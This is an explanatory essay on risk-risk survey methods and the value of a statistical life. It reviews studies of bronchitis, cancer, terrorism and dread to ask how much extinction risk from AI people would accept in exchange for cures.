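# Trading Extinction Risk from AI against Longer Lives: Risk-Risk Methods, Models and Surveys

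## Trading one risk of death for another

A risk-risk trade-off means accepting more of one risk of death or illness in return for less of another, with no money involved. Economists mostly study such choices for ordinary hazards such as road accidents and disease, but artificial intelligence (AI) could involve the same kind of choice on a much larger scale. Suppose a programme to develop very capable AI would cure the major diseases but also carry some probability of catastrophe, meaning an event that kills all or nearly all humans. What probability of catastrophe would a person accept in return for the cures?

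Charles Jones, a Stanford economist who models long-run growth, suggests that AI's cures and its danger may be linked. In *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?*, a 2024 article from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, he says that AI might cure cancer and heart disease, but that machines clever enough to do so may also be able to kill everyone. He allows that both outcomes may prove unlikely. If he is right about the link, nobody can have the cures without the danger. If safer, narrower tools could deliver the same cures, there would be much less reason to accept that danger.

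### Statistical deaths and what people pay to avoid them

Small risks mean little for one person at a time, so economists add them up over a population. *Valuation of Health Risks*, a survey article on the economics of health, gives the standard example. Five people in a population of 10,000 die of a certain cancer each year. A screening programme would cut the number to four, lowering each person's yearly risk by 1 in 10,000. Because nobody can say in advance whose life the programme will save, the death it prevents is called a statistical death. If the 10,000 people would pay an average of $100 each for the programme, they would pay $1 million in total. This is the value of a statistical life, the total amount a population would pay for small risk reductions that prevent one expected death.

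The term "value of a statistical life" misleads many people. The $1 million is the sum of many small payments for small changes in risk, not an estimate of what anyone would pay to save a particular person from certain death. *Mortality Risk Valuation*, a set of answers from the US Environmental Protection Agency, compares this misunderstanding to a mugger's demand for "your money or your life". The agency has proposed the plainer term "value of mortality risk reduction", and the UK government uses "value of a prevented fatality".

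One way to estimate the $100 in the example is from behaviour in markets. Dangerous jobs tend to pay more than otherwise similar safe jobs, and the difference indicates how much workers want in return for the danger. *Valuation of Health Risks* describes the method of Gentry and Viscusi (2016), who found that one extra death a year per 100,000 workers was associated with 0.16% higher hourly wages. This implied a value of $5.36 million per statistical life.

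Researchers infer stated preferences, by contrast, from answers to survey questions. In another study that the survey article describes, Hammitt and Haninger (2017) showed members of a US internet panel a grid of 10,000 squares, with a few coloured squares representing the chance of an illness. They offered a programme that would remove one or two of the coloured squares for between $10 and $2,000 a year. They then doubled the price for people who said yes and halved it for people who said no. Respondents would pay roughly twice as much for twice the reduction, as the theory predicts for small risks.

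No wage includes a premium for the risk of human extinction. Evidence about what risk people would accept from AI therefore has to come from questions of this second type, or from models that use numbers estimated from smaller risks.

### Why money is an awkward unit

Jones (2025), in *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.'s existential risk?*, starts from the value US agencies place on a statistical life, about $10 million. At that value, a person would pay 1% of $10 million, or $100,000, to avoid a 1% risk of death. Average GDP per person is around $85,000, but Jones points out that the payment covers all the remaining years of a life, perhaps 40 or more, so it need not come out of one year's income. The same rule values avoiding a 10% risk at $1 million per person, or almost twelve years of average GDP per person. Most people could not pay that much, even if they wanted to.

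The trouble lies partly in the theory. Let p be a person's chance of surviving the year. Let A(w) be the utility (wellbeing, expressed as a number) that she gets from wealth w if she lives, and D(w) the utility of leaving that wealth to others if she dies. Her expected utility is p·A(w) + (1 − p)·D(w). A slightly better chance of survival is worth A(w) − D(w) to her per unit of probability. Paying for it costs her the use of the money, whether she would have been alive to spend it or dead and leaving it to her heirs. The value of a statistical life is the gain divided by the cost:

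VSL = [A(w) − D(w)] ÷ [p·A′(w) + (1 − p)·D′(w)]

Here A′(w) and D′(w) stand for the extra utility of one more dollar in life and in death.

A richer person has more to lose by dying, which raises the numerator of this formula, and misses each dollar less, which lowers the denominator. Official figures therefore rise with incomes. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) puts the value at $9.1 million for 2012 and $14.2 million for 2025, with the increase due entirely to prices and real incomes. Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, notes that European estimates are about half the American ones, in line with GDP per head. This difference does not mean that Europeans mind dying half as much. A worldwide survey that asked people to price extinction in dollars would largely measure their wealth.

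People also have little use for money after death. Suppose, as a limiting case, that a person cares nothing for her wealth after she dies, so that D′(w) is zero. The denominator is then p·A′(w), and a fall in her chance of survival from nearly 1 to one half doubles the value of a statistical life. It doubles because she is half as likely to be alive to spend the money on anything else, not because her life has become twice as good. Economists call this the dead-anyway effect. It grows with the level of risk, and the AI question involves large risks.

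The legal scholar Richard Posner observed that people asked what payment they would accept for a one-in-two risk of death might well demand an infinite sum. For a risk as tiny as that of a particle accelerator destroying the Earth, he instead chose a value of $50,000 per life. *The Black Hole Case* (2009), which examines his treatment of planet-ending accidents, rejects this adjustment, arguing that the value of a life does not change with the probability of losing it. It uses $5 million for each of six billion people, or $30 quadrillion in total, which is a hundred times Posner's valuation of the same deaths.

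Willingness to pay also has an upper limit. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) calculates the share of all consumption a benevolent planner would give up to remove the risk of extinction from AI. The share is often large when the planner is mildly risk-averse. A more risk-averse planner would either not build the AI at all or give up almost all consumption to remove the risk. When the share is already that high, it can't distinguish a bad risk from one twice as bad, because it has little room to rise.

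A question that sets one risk against another avoids several of these difficulties. In *Pricing Environmental Health Risks*, Viscusi, Magat and Huber (1991) asked shoppers to weigh chronic bronchitis against death on the road. They preferred this method for several reasons. Some people cannot imagine taking a higher risk of serious illness for any finite sum, and questions about dollars alarm them. Questions about two risks keep respondents thinking about risk throughout, and their answers are not limited by their household budgets. Officials who dislike putting dollar values on health may also be more willing to use the results. Viscusi and colleagues had reason to suspect that people find such questions easier, but admitted that they had not formally tested this.

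They also claimed that if a person dislikes uncertainty equally in both risks, that dislike cancels out, and her answer reflects only how bad the two outcomes are to her. This condition is plausible for bronchitis and car crashes, but much less so when one outcome is her own death from cancer and the other is the death of everyone.

### Probability, acceptance and permission

Debates about AI often confuse how likely catastrophe is with how much risk a person would accept and whether anyone may impose that risk on others. Different kinds of evidence are relevant to each question.

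Jones reports that Grace and colleagues (2024) surveyed more than 2,500 researchers who had published in leading AI outlets, and that the median estimate of existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording. These forecasts do not measure how much risk the researchers would accept. Someone who believes the risk is 10% but would accept only 1% should oppose the programme, while someone with those figures reversed should welcome it.

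Physicists have previously confused a limit on acceptable risk with an estimate of the actual risk. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (Kent, 2003) describes a published interview with Arthur Compton, a senior figure in the wartime atomic bomb project, about the fear that a bomb might ignite the atmosphere. Compton reportedly said that he would have stopped the tests if the chance of global catastrophe had exceeded three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly lower. The number is understandable as a limit on acceptable risk, but it has no apparent basis as an estimate. The physicist Hans Bethe thought that Compton had made it up and that it was far too large.

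The same paper discusses a later dispute over whether a collider at Brookhaven in New York State could produce a particle that would consume the Earth. One group of physicists derived an upper bound of 2 in 100 million over the machine's ten-year life and called it "safe and stringent". Kent doubted the assumptions behind such bounds, but his main objection applied even if the bound was correct. Multiplied by the world's population, it allows for up to 120 expected deaths. He estimated that to be consistent with ordinary policy on radiation hazards, the risk could be no higher than about 1 in 10^15 a year, even with no weight on future generations. That is about two million times stricter than the physicists' bound. More physics could not have resolved this disagreement, because it was about how much risk to accept.

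Kent's complaint about procedure concerns permission. He objected that scientists chosen by the people in charge of an experiment were using their own personal standards to decide what risk was acceptable for everyone. In the SIEPR article, Jones raises a similar worry that the entrepreneurs who design AI systems may tolerate more risk than the average person. Evidence that people would accept a risk does not settle whether anyone may impose it. If six people in ten would take a 5% chance of extinction in exchange for the cures, the other four would face the same 5% chance. A respondent may also accept a gamble for herself while denying that anyone has the right to make it for her neighbours.

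What follows is about acceptance. Estimates of probability and arguments about permission come in where they affect how people answer.

### A yearly risk to one person and a single risk to everybody

Nearly all the evidence on the value of a statistical life concerns small, recurring risks. EPA says its regulations lower yearly mortality risks by up to 1 in 1,000. Even in forestry, fishing and hunting, the most dangerous group of occupations that Gentry and Viscusi report, only about 70 in 100,000 workers die on the job each year. The researchers' estimates of the risk from AI are about a hundred times higher than either figure.

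They also differ in timing. A risk of 1% a year, repeated for 40 years, gives a 33% chance of death over the period, whereas a one-off risk of 1% stays at 1%. The two are easy to confuse. The SIEPR article presents Jones's 2024 work with a 1% chance of the end of the world in any given year, while Jones later summarises that work as being about a one-time risk. A respondent who hears only "a 1% risk" could reasonably take it to mean an annual risk or a one-time risk.

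The largest difference between extinction risk and ordinary risks of death is that everybody shares the outcome. If 10,000 people each face a separate 1-in-10,000 risk of dying this year, one of them dies on average. There is a 37% chance that nobody dies, and practically no chance that everyone does. If they instead share a single 1-in-10,000 risk, almost certainly nobody dies, but if anyone does, they all do. The expected number of deaths is one in both cases, so a method that counts only expected deaths treats them as equal. Many people would not, because if the shared risk occurs, no one is left to mourn, rebuild or have children.

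Chevalier objects to Jones's use of the official figures because they come from settings such as car and aeroplane safety, where extinction is not at stake. Applying them to AI assumes that the loss of all human life equals the sum of the individual losses. Surprisingly, actual government spending suggests that extinction is treated as less bad than that. Chevalier took asteroid defence as a comparable case, generously estimated US spending at $3 billion, and guessed that it had halved the risk of a devastating impact. These numbers imply a value of about $0.75 million per American life, a tenth of what Jones's approach would imply. Chevalier suggests that people may really regard extinction as less bad than the sum of its deaths, or that the public has trouble judging very small probabilities and so puts little pressure on governments to spend. The second explanation seems at least as likely,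 but the spending figures are consistent with both.

The models, thought experiments and surveys that bear on the AI trade address different versions of the question. In Jones's models, a representative person weighs extinction against higher consumption and longer life. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, likens the decision to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, and counts only the interests of people who already exist. Patients in medical studies consider only their own deaths. In thought experiments, one person names the highest risk they would accept on humanity's behalf, often for a prize other than health. An opinion poll may ask whether catastrophe is likely without mentioning any benefit. A figure of 5% from one of these sources may therefore have little in common with a figure of 5% from another.

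## How a risk-risk survey finds the point of indifference

Few people could say outright how many cases of bronchitis are as bad as one death on the road, so a risk-risk survey has them make a series of choices between two options. The survey changes one of the risks after each answer and stops when the respondent no longer prefers either option. Simple arithmetic then gives her trade-off rate, the number of units of one risk that she treats as equal to one unit of the other.

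The method borrows from market research. Magat, Viscusi and Huber (1988), in *Paired Comparison and Contingent Valuation Approaches to Morbidity Risk Valuation*, asked 368 shoppers about bleach and drain opener. Some questions asked directly how much more they would pay for a safer product. Others asked them to choose between two products with different prices and injury risks. A computer used the first two choices to select the next three pairs. The choices implied higher values for avoiding an injury than the direct questions did, so the form of a question can change the answer even when the injury is the same. The same researchers' 1991 study of chronic bronchitis kept the adaptive computer interview but replaced the price with a second risk.

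### Two places to live

A marketing firm recruited 389 shoppers for the bronchitis study at a blue-collar mall in Greensboro, North Carolina. Most people don't know what severe chronic bronchitis involves, so respondents answered about 40 preparatory questions on a computer before they were offered any choices. The program described 13 consequences of the disease, including lifelong breathlessness, frequent chest infections, periods of depression, stays in hospital and a portable oxygen tank. Respondents rated how bad each one would be on a 49-point scale. Viscusi and colleagues asked for these ratings to make people think about the disease and did not use them in any calculations.

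The computer then asked each respondent to imagine moving to one of two areas that differed only in the yearly risks of contracting chronic bronchitis and of dying in a car accident. Both risks were lower in either area than where the respondent lived, so nobody had to consider accepting more danger. The computer also asked respondents whether they smoked and how many miles they drove, and told them it had used their answers to calculate the risks on the screen, but everyone saw the same numbers, as the researchers explained at the end of the interview.

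Each area can be written as a pair of numbers giving new cases of bronchitis and road deaths per 100,000 people per year. The first choice tested whether respondents understood the task. One area had risks of (75, 15) and the other (55, 11), so the second had lower risks of both. Just over four-fifths of the sample chose it at the first attempt. After further explanation, fewer than 1% still chose wrongly, and the researchers dropped them.

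The real questions began with Area 1 at (75, 15) and Area 2 at (55, 19). Area 2 therefore had 20 fewer cases of bronchitis per 100,000 people but 4 more road deaths. The researchers had used pretests to choose these figures so that about half of respondents would prefer each area. If a respondent preferred Area 2, the computer made it less attractive by raising its bronchitis risk. If she preferred Area 1, the computer made Area 2 more attractive by lowering its road-death risk. It repeated the question with new figures until she was indifferent. Only the figures for Area 2 changed, because people find it easier to follow changes in one option than in two.

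### From the answers to a rate

At the indifference point, the formula is:

trade-off rate = increase in road-death risk ÷ decrease in bronchitis risk

Suppose a respondent prefers Area 2 at (55, 19) to Area 1 at (75, 15). The computer raises Area 2's bronchitis risk to 60, and she still prefers that area. At 65, she says she would be equally happy in either area. Her trade-off rate is (19 − 15) ÷ (75 − 65) = 0.4, so she treats one case of bronchitis as equal to 0.4 of a road death.

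Another respondent prefers Area 1 at first. The computer lowers Area 2's road-death risk from 19, and she becomes indifferent when it reaches 17. Her rate is (17 − 15) ÷ (75 − 55) = 0.1, so she minds bronchitis much less, relative to death, than the first respondent does.

The formula comes from the theory of expected utility. Let H, C and D stand for being healthy, having chronic bronchitis and dying on the road, and let U be the utility of each. Write x₁ and y₁ for the bronchitis and road-death risks in Area 1, and x₂ and y₂ for those in Area 2. If the two areas are equally good, their expected utilities are equal:

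x₁U(C) + y₁U(D) + (1 − x₁ − y₁)U(H) = x₂U(C) + y₂U(D) + (1 − x₂ − y₂)U(H)

Rearranging this gives:

(y₂ − y₁) ÷ (x₁ − x₂) = [U(H) − U(C)] ÷ [U(H) − U(D)]

The left side is the trade-off rate, and the right side is the loss from bronchitis as a share of the loss from death. A rate of 0.4 therefore means that living with bronchitis is as bad as a gamble with a 40% chance of death and a 60% chance of full health. Doctors' surveys sometimes ask patients about such a gamble directly, in a question called the standard gamble. Viscusi and colleagues instead inferred the rate from the Greensboro shoppers' choices between risks of a few in 100,000.

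This inference works only if the trade-off rate stays the same as the risks grow. *The Effect of Information on Health Risk Valuations* (Krupnick and Cropper, 1992) describes a second series of questions in the Greensboro interview that partly tests this. These questions compared the same Area 1, at (75, 15), with an area at (95, 11), which had more bronchitis and fewer road deaths. If people follow expected utility, both series should give the same rate. In Krupnick and Cropper's reanalysis, the median rate was 0.32 in the first series and about 0.27 in the second, which is fairly close. But the risks were tiny in both series, and Viscusi and colleagues warned that their results might not hold for large changes in risk, such as those in a question about extinction.

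### What the shoppers answered

The median respondent treated a case of chronic bronchitis as equal to 0.32 of a road death. The mean was 0.68, more than twice as high, because a minority gave very high rates. The tenth-percentile rate was 0.12, and the highest was 4, the maximum the program could record. About a fifth of those who gave usable answers rated bronchitis worse than death.

Viscusi and colleagues suggested two reasons for this. Some people may really prefer a quick death to decades of breathlessness and oxygen tanks. Others may have believed that, as good drivers, they faced less danger on the road than the screen showed. They would then have accepted extra road risk too readily, and their answers would overstate how bad they thought bronchitis was.

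A person's rate was not significantly related to her age, income, education or smoking. The researchers had expected this for income, because a richer person would pay more to avoid both bronchitis and death, and the two effects should roughly cancel when one risk is divided by the other.

Only about two-thirds of respondents gave usable answers. The researchers excluded people who kept choosing one area even after the other had become better, people who were indifferent to every pair, and people who reversed their first choice when the computer started again. They also excluded anyone who switched only at the very last question, because the program then had no indifference point to record. Krupnick and Cropper pointed out that this last pattern is not an inconsistency, since the person may care so much about one of the risks that her rate lies outside the program's range. The same rule in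 a survey about extinction could remove people who would refuse almost any chance of it, leaving a sample that is more tolerant of that risk than the public is.

### Chaining the rate to a money value

About half the sample also chose between areas that differed in bronchitis risk and cost of living. If someone would pay $100 a year more to live where the bronchitis risk is 55 in 100,000 instead of 75 in 100,000, she values avoiding one statistical case at $100 ÷ 0.0002, or $500,000. The other half answered similar questions about road deaths and the cost of living. The median values were $457,000 for a case of bronchitis and $2.29 million for a road death.

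A risk-risk rate can produce a money value too, if someone supplies a value for the death:

value of avoiding one case = trade-off rate × value of a statistical life

At a value of $2 million per statistical life, the median rate of 0.32 gives $640,000 per case of bronchitis, and at $5 million it gives $1.6 million. An agency that later changes its value per statistical life can keep the survey's rate and redo the multiplication, so its figures for illness and death stay in proportion.

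Half of the sample had answered questions about road deaths and money. To get a dollar value for a case of bronchitis, the researchers multiplied each of these people's value for avoiding a road death by how bad they rated bronchitis relative to death. The median was $800,000 per case. The mean was almost $7 million, largely because one respondent rated bronchitis as four times as bad as death and valued avoiding a road death at $80 million, which implies $320 million per case. Both answers were the highest that the program allowed, and the researchers concluded that this person had probably not understood the task.

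They then checked whether the different answers agreed. In the money questions, the median value of avoiding bronchitis was $457,000, or 20% of the $2,286,000 for avoiding a road death. In the risk-risk questions, the median was 32%. They also divided $457,000 by 0.32, which implies a value of $1.43 million for a road death, against the $2.29 million that respondents gave directly. They described the results as reasonably consistent. The second check adds little to the first, because it rearranges the same three medians and so finds the same gap, a factor of 1.6. The means agree much less well, implying $1.3 million for a road death against a direct answer of $8.2 million.

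A factor of 1.6 is respectable for a first attempt at valuing an unfamiliar disease. But the researchers preferred risk-risk questions because people struggle with questions about money, and if the money answers are unreliable, agreement with them is little evidence that risk-risk questions are better.

### Does knowing the disease change the answer?

Krupnick and Cropper tested the method on people familiar with lung disease. They advertised in newspapers for adults in the Washington, DC area who had a relative with a chronic lung condition, and paid each one $25 to take the survey. Of the 189 who completed it, about half answered an unchanged version of the Greensboro questions.

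The people with a sick relative were younger and had higher household incomes than the shoppers, so Krupnick and Cropper adjusted for age, income, education and other characteristics before comparing the two groups. Those with a sick relative were willing to pay significantly more to lower their risk of bronchitis. Before the adjustments, their average was $2.08 million per case, against $0.93 million for the shoppers. The cost of living was about 10% higher in Washington than in Greensboro, which could explain only a small part of this difference. The two groups' answers to the risk-risk questions did not differ significantly.

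The remaining respondents answered a version that replaced the standard description of bronchitis with a disease "like your relative's". As before, the change raised the money answers, even after adjusting for how severe the relative's symptoms were, but had no clear effect on the risk-risk answers.

Krupnick and Cropper concluded that answers to risk-risk questions may be more stable. They also considered another explanation, that people who have watched a relative suffer feel more strongly about both bronchitis and death, which would leave the ratio between them unchanged. A referee objected that the risk-risk answers varied so much from person to person that the study could easily have missed a real difference. Krupnick and Cropper replied that the gap between the two groups' averages was less than 15%, which is small in itself, not just relative to the scatter. This partly answers the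 objection, but the study could still have missed a moderate effect, because it had only 77 usable first-series answers from people with sick relatives who took the unchanged survey.

Also, stable answers are a strength only if the true value has not changed. Someone who lives with a sick parent may learn that lung disease is worse than she had imagined. A good measure should then give a higher value, and the money answers were the ones that rose.

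Answers also varied about as much among people who knew the disease as among people who didn't. Krupnick and Cropper had expected less variation among those who knew it, because those people would do less guessing.

### Road death as a yardstick for cancer and nerve disease

If respondents compare several diseases with the same risk of road death, researchers can compare the diseases with one another. Magat, Viscusi and Huber (1996) used this approach in *A reference lottery metric for valuing health* for cancer of the lymph system and a disease of the nerves in the hands and feet. The details are in a draft report to the EPA, *Incorporating Uncertainty in Risk Communication* by Viscusi and Magat (1991).

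The sample was 783 adults, again from a mall in Greensboro. The interview took the same form as before but gave risks per million instead of per 100,000. It described nerve disease as incurable and often painful but not fatal. It presented lymph cancer in two forms, a "curable" one with a 10% chance of death and a "terminal" one that always kills.

The median respondent treated a case of nerve disease as equal to 0.40 of a road death, curable lymph cancer as 0.625, and terminal lymph cancer as exactly one. At an illustrative $4 million per statistical life, the values per case are $1.6 million, $2.5 million and $4 million.

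The order of the ratings is sensible, but the gaps between them are harder to explain. The terminal cancer is ten times as likely to kill a patient as the curable one, yet the median respondent rated it only 1.6 times as bad. Taken literally, the two medians imply that getting lymph cancer and recovering completely is 0.58 times as bad as dying on the road, which would make it worse than an incurable nerve disease. Viscusi and Magat mentioned dread of cancer only to explain why a few people might rate even the curable form as worse than death on the road. The same dread may have raised the median rating, or respondents may have paid too little attention to the difference between a 10% and a 100% chance of death. Either explanation would matter for a survey about AI, which would have to describe a frightening outcome and get people to take its probability seriously.

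### How far anyone tested the claimed advantage

Viscusi and colleagues claimed that people find it easier to weigh one risk against another than to weigh a risk against money. They had not tested this, and they ended the 1991 paper by asking others to do so. The later studies contain some relevant evidence.

Inconsistent answers are one sign that people find the questions difficult. Krupnick and Cropper counted the respondents who failed the consistency rules in each series of questions. Among the Greensboro shoppers who answered both kinds of question about bronchitis, 39% and 35% failed in the two risk-risk series and 40% in the money series. Among people with sick relatives who answered the same questions, the figures were 19%, 20% and 26%. Both groups therefore failed the risk-risk questions only slightly less often, although they answered the money questions last, after some practice.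 The place of the interview seems to have mattered more. Krupnick and Cropper used a quiet room with someone present to answer questions, and recommended the same for future surveys.

The draft report to the EPA has stronger evidence against the money questions. Viscusi and Magat divided respondents into eight groups and gave each a different opening choice between a lower risk of nerve disease and a lower cost of living. If people had a settled view of how bad nerve disease is, every group should have reached about the same value. For each group, the table compares the value per case that would make a respondent indifferent between the two opening options with the group's final median value.

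| Cut in yearly risk of nerve disease (per million) | Extra yearly cost of living | Value per case implied by the opening choice | Median value per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 140 | $250 | $1.8 million | $2.1 million |
| 140 | $500 | $3.6 million | $5.7 million |
| 100 | $250 | $2.5 million | $2.5 million |
| 100 | $500 | $5 million | $8 million |
| 50 | $250 | $5 million | $5 million |
| 50 | $500 | $10 million | $10 million |
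| 10 | $250 | $25 million | $25 million |
| 10 | $500 | $50 million | $50 million |

In five of the eight groups, the median is exactly the value the researchers built into their first question. The groups were small (23 to 73 people each), but the pattern is clear. People reacted to a few hundred dollars and hardly noticed whether the money bought a risk reduction of 10 or 100 in a million.

Viscusi and Magat also compared the answers with ratings that respondents had given earlier in the interview, on a nine-point scale, of how important it was to avoid each symptom. For all three diseases, people who gave higher ratings also gave higher risk-risk rates. Their money values did not rise with their ratings, which is unsurprising if the opening question largely determined those values. The risk-risk answers did less well on a stricter test. People who rated the symptoms of nerve disease as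 worse than those of lymph cancer did not reliably give nerve disease the higher risk-risk rate, which the researchers attributed to noise in one of the measures.

When the researchers gave different groups different opening figures in the money questions, the opening figure affected the answers. They did not run this test on the risk-risk questions, where each disease had a single opening choice between the disease and road death. Those choices corresponded to rates of 0.27 for nerve disease, 0.5 for curable cancer and 0.67 for terminal cancer, and the medians were in the same order, at 0.40, 0.625 and 1. The bronchitis study had opened at 0.2 and found a median of 0.32. In all four cases the median was between 1.25 and 1.6 times the opening rate. This may only mean that the pretests worked, since the researchers had chosen opening figures close to the answers they expected.

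## How the cause of death changes the answers, and where the method fails

The median shopper in Greensboro considered a death from terminal lymph cancer exactly as bad as a death on the road. If people felt this way about every cause of death, an analyst could weigh extinction against disease by counting the expected deaths on each side. Otherwise, she also needs to know how much worse people consider one kind of death than another. Economists have asked people to make such comparisons for deaths from pollution, terrorism, fires, rail crashes and cancer. Most of their estimates rate one kind of death as at most twice as bad as another, but many of the underlying answers are hard to take at face value.

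### Pollution control against other ways of saving lives

Subramanian and Cropper (2000), in *Public Choices Between Life Saving Programs*, analysed 1,013 telephone interviews with a random sample of American households. Each respondent chose between a pollution control programme and a public health programme that protects people one at a time, such as cancer screening. Respondents had to say which was best for society in a state where they did not live, so their answers were about public policy rather than their own safety.

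Interviewers first told respondents that both programmes would cost the same and save the same number of lives each year. Depending on the pair, between 54% and 72% chose the environmental programme. The interviewers then said that the rejected programme would save several times as many lives, and asked again. From these answers and ratings of each programme, the researchers estimated how many lives each would have to save for the median respondent to be indifferent. The table also gives the share of people who still chose the environmental programme at the most extreme ratio offered.

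| Public health programme | Environmental programme | Lives the health programme must save to match 100 saved by the environmental one | Still chose the environmental programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoking education | Industrial air pollution control | 159 | 21% at 100 to 1 |
| Colon cancer screening | Drinking water treatment | 107 | 27% at 100 to 1 |
| Passenger airbags | Car emission controls | 83 | 30% at 100 to 1 |
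| Pneumonia vaccine | Industrial air pollution control | 162 | 15% at 300 to 1 |
| Radon control in homes | Workplace smoking ban | 206 | 13% at 100 to 1 |
| Radon control in homes | Pesticide ban on fruit | 213 | 16% at 500 to 1 |

For the median respondent, the type of programme never mattered by more than a factor of about 2.1. Respondents also rated each programme and its target on ten-point scales, and these ratings help to explain the differences. Rating one risk as 10% more serious than another made up for saving about 15% fewer lives. Whether the victims were to blame for their exposure made almost no difference, and how easily they could have avoided it made little. This is surprising because psychologists had often used involuntary exposure and lack of control to explain why the public favours environmental rules. It suggests that people might not give much extra weight to a risk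 from AI merely because they had not chosen it, although pollution and smoking are very different from AI.

The ratios reflect more than deaths. More than three-quarters of respondents believed that controls on factory or car pollution would cost more than the alternative, although the interviewer told them to assume equal costs. Over half of those who chose to control air pollution also mentioned other benefits, such as cleaner air. People asked to trade extinction risk for cures may likewise consider their own beliefs about what else AI would do.

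### Terrorism, natural disasters and traffic

*Valuing the Risk of Death from Terrorist Attacks* (Robinson, Hammitt and colleagues, 2010) reviewed 15 studies of how people value different risks. Only one, by Viscusi (2009), dealt with terrorism. He surveyed a nationally representative sample of 1,108 Americans. In the terrorism questions, he first reminded them how many people had died in the attacks of 11 September 2001, then asked them to choose between two policies with the same cost, one preventing deaths from terrorism and the other deaths in traffic. A similar series of questions compared natural disasters with traffic.

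Respondents valued preventing a terrorism death about as highly as preventing a traffic death, and about twice as highly as preventing a death in a natural disaster. In Vanderbilt Law School's summary of the research, *Study by W. Kip Viscusi looks at values assigned to fatalities*, Viscusi suggests that the gap arises because people dread terrorism and feel that they cannot control it, but partly blame the victims of natural disasters for living in dangerous places. Robinson and colleagues wondered whether the answers would have differed if the survey had not opened with the 2001 attacks.

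The equal value placed on preventing terrorism deaths and traffic deaths is harder to interpret. Most Americans are far more likely to die on the road than in an attack, so they have a selfish reason to favour the traffic policy. But they may also dread terrorism more, and the two effects may roughly cancel out.

### Taking dread apart from exposure

In *Dread risks*, Chilton, Jones-Lee and colleagues (2006) tried to measure the two effects separately. They interviewed 157 people in Newcastle, Norwich and Edinburgh, mostly in groups of four, for the UK Health and Safety Executive. They used "dread" to mean everything other than probability that makes one cause of death worse than another, including pain, blame and lack of control.

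Participants first saw the average yearly risk of several kinds of fatal accident and adjusted each figure to fit their own lives. Someone who rarely took the train might lower her risk of dying in a rail accident from 40 in 50 million to 5. The researchers then hid the causes behind labels such as "Accident A" and gave only the starting risks. They asked which of two risks a participant would rather see rise by 10 or 30 in 50 million, and increased the chosen one until she switched. Later they asked again with the causes named. The starting risks were the same both times, so any change in her answer should reflect dread:

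dread effect of B relative to A = trade-off rate with causes named ÷ trade-off rate with causes hidden

Both rates are in units of A per unit of B. Suppose that while the causes are hidden, she is indifferent between 10 more chances in 50 million of accident A and 10 more of accident B. Once she learns that A is being hit by a car and B is a rail crash, she would accept up to 20 more chances of A to avoid 10 of B. Her rate has risen from 1 to 2, so her dread effect for rail crashes is 2.

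The average dread effect, relative to pedestrian accidents, was 0.81 for accidents in the home and 1.88 for drowning. For people in cars, it was 1.67 in one half of the sample and 1.40 in the other. Fires in public places scored 5.80 and rail accidents 8.65. Participants dreaded murder most. The rail figure looks too high, because when participants simply ranked the causes by how much they feared them, they put rail accidents only slightly above car accidents.

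Rail accidents and public fires are also among the rarest causes on the list. Chilton and colleagues used a simple regression to explore how dread and exposure might together affect what people would pay for safety. It predicted nearly the same value for preventing a rail death as for preventing a road death, but dread accounted for 98% of the rail value and only about a fifth of the road value. They had very few data points, drawn from different surveys, and offered the exercise only as an illustration. If the pattern is real, the weight a person gives to extinction from AI would depend partly on how likely she already thinks it is.

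### Cancer, and risks with unknown odds

How much extinction risk people would accept in exchange for cures also depends on how bad they consider the deaths that the cures would prevent. Of the studies that Robinson and colleagues reviewed, Van Houtven, Sullivan and Dockins (2008) found the largest premium for cancer. In their survey of 1,010 Americans, respondents treated a cancer death as up to three times as bad as a death in a car accident, although most ratios were below two. The questions described both the illness before death and the delay before the illness began, so the premium combines the suffering, the dread of cancer and a discount for the delay.

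Hammitt and Liu (2004) found a smaller premium for cancer in Taiwan, about a third over similar diseases. Hammitt and Haninger (2010) surveyed 2,018 Americans and found similar values for deaths from cancer, other diseases and car accidents. Even the Greensboro result is ambiguous, because the interview did not mention any delay before death. Some shoppers may have thought dying of cancer was worse than dying on the road but given it less weight because they assumed it would happen many years later.

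Experts also disagree widely about the probability of AI catastrophe, which is true of few everyday hazards. Some evidence suggests that people dislike such ambiguity. In Riddel and Shaw's (2006) study of nuclear waste transport, doubling the ambiguity raised the compensation people wanted by about 75%. Shogren (2005) found that ambiguity raised values for food-borne illness by a factor of 1.3 to 2, but most of those differences were not statistically significant.

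Robinson and colleagues concluded that dread and ambiguity might raise the value of preventing a terrorism death to at most twice the usual value. They set aside a few much larger ratios, including those of Chilton and colleagues for rail accidents and public fires, because they suspected that respondents had not understood the size of the risk reductions. They may well have been right, but their upper limit depends partly on their judgment about which answers to trust.

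### Ignoring how large the change is

A trade-off rate means little if people would have given the same answer to a risk ten times as large. In the telephone survey, most people moved to whichever programme saved more lives, but the share choosing it did not rise steadily as its advantage grew. Subramanian and Cropper concluded that people were reacting to which programme saved more lives, not to how many more it saved.

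The problem may be worse for rare disasters. In a Japanese survey by Itaoka and colleagues (2006), respondents valued preventing a death in a nuclear power disaster 60 times as highly as preventing one from routine fossil-fuel generation. Robinson and colleagues attributed this to insensitivity to the low probability of a nuclear disaster. If people pictured the disaster and ignored its probability, dividing their answers by a very small expected number of deaths would produce a very large value per death. Respondents could make the same mistake when asked about extinction.

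The hidden-cause questions in the British study show people using the numbers in unexpected ways. Suppose the yearly risk of Accident A is 400 in 50 million and that of Accident B is 10. With the causes hidden, one death is as bad as the other, and a person should care only about her total chance of survival. Write p and q for the starting risks of A and B, and suppose the accidents are independent. An extra risk x of A is then as bad as an extra risk y of B when:

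(1 − p − x)(1 − q) = (1 − p)(1 − q − y), so that y = x(1 − q) ÷ (1 − p)

With these figures, an increase of 10 in 50 million in the chance of A is equivalent to an increase of 10.00008 in 50 million in the chance of B. She should therefore switch almost as soon as one increase becomes larger than the other.

Only 11 of the 145 people who gave usable answers followed some version of this rule. Another 112 tried to make the two total risks more equal. In its extreme form, their rule treats 400 more chances of B as equal to 10 more of A, because each increase brings that risk to 410. The remaining 22 tried to make the percentage increases more equal. In its extreme form, their rule treats 400 more chances of A as equal to 10 more of B, because each increase doubles that risk.

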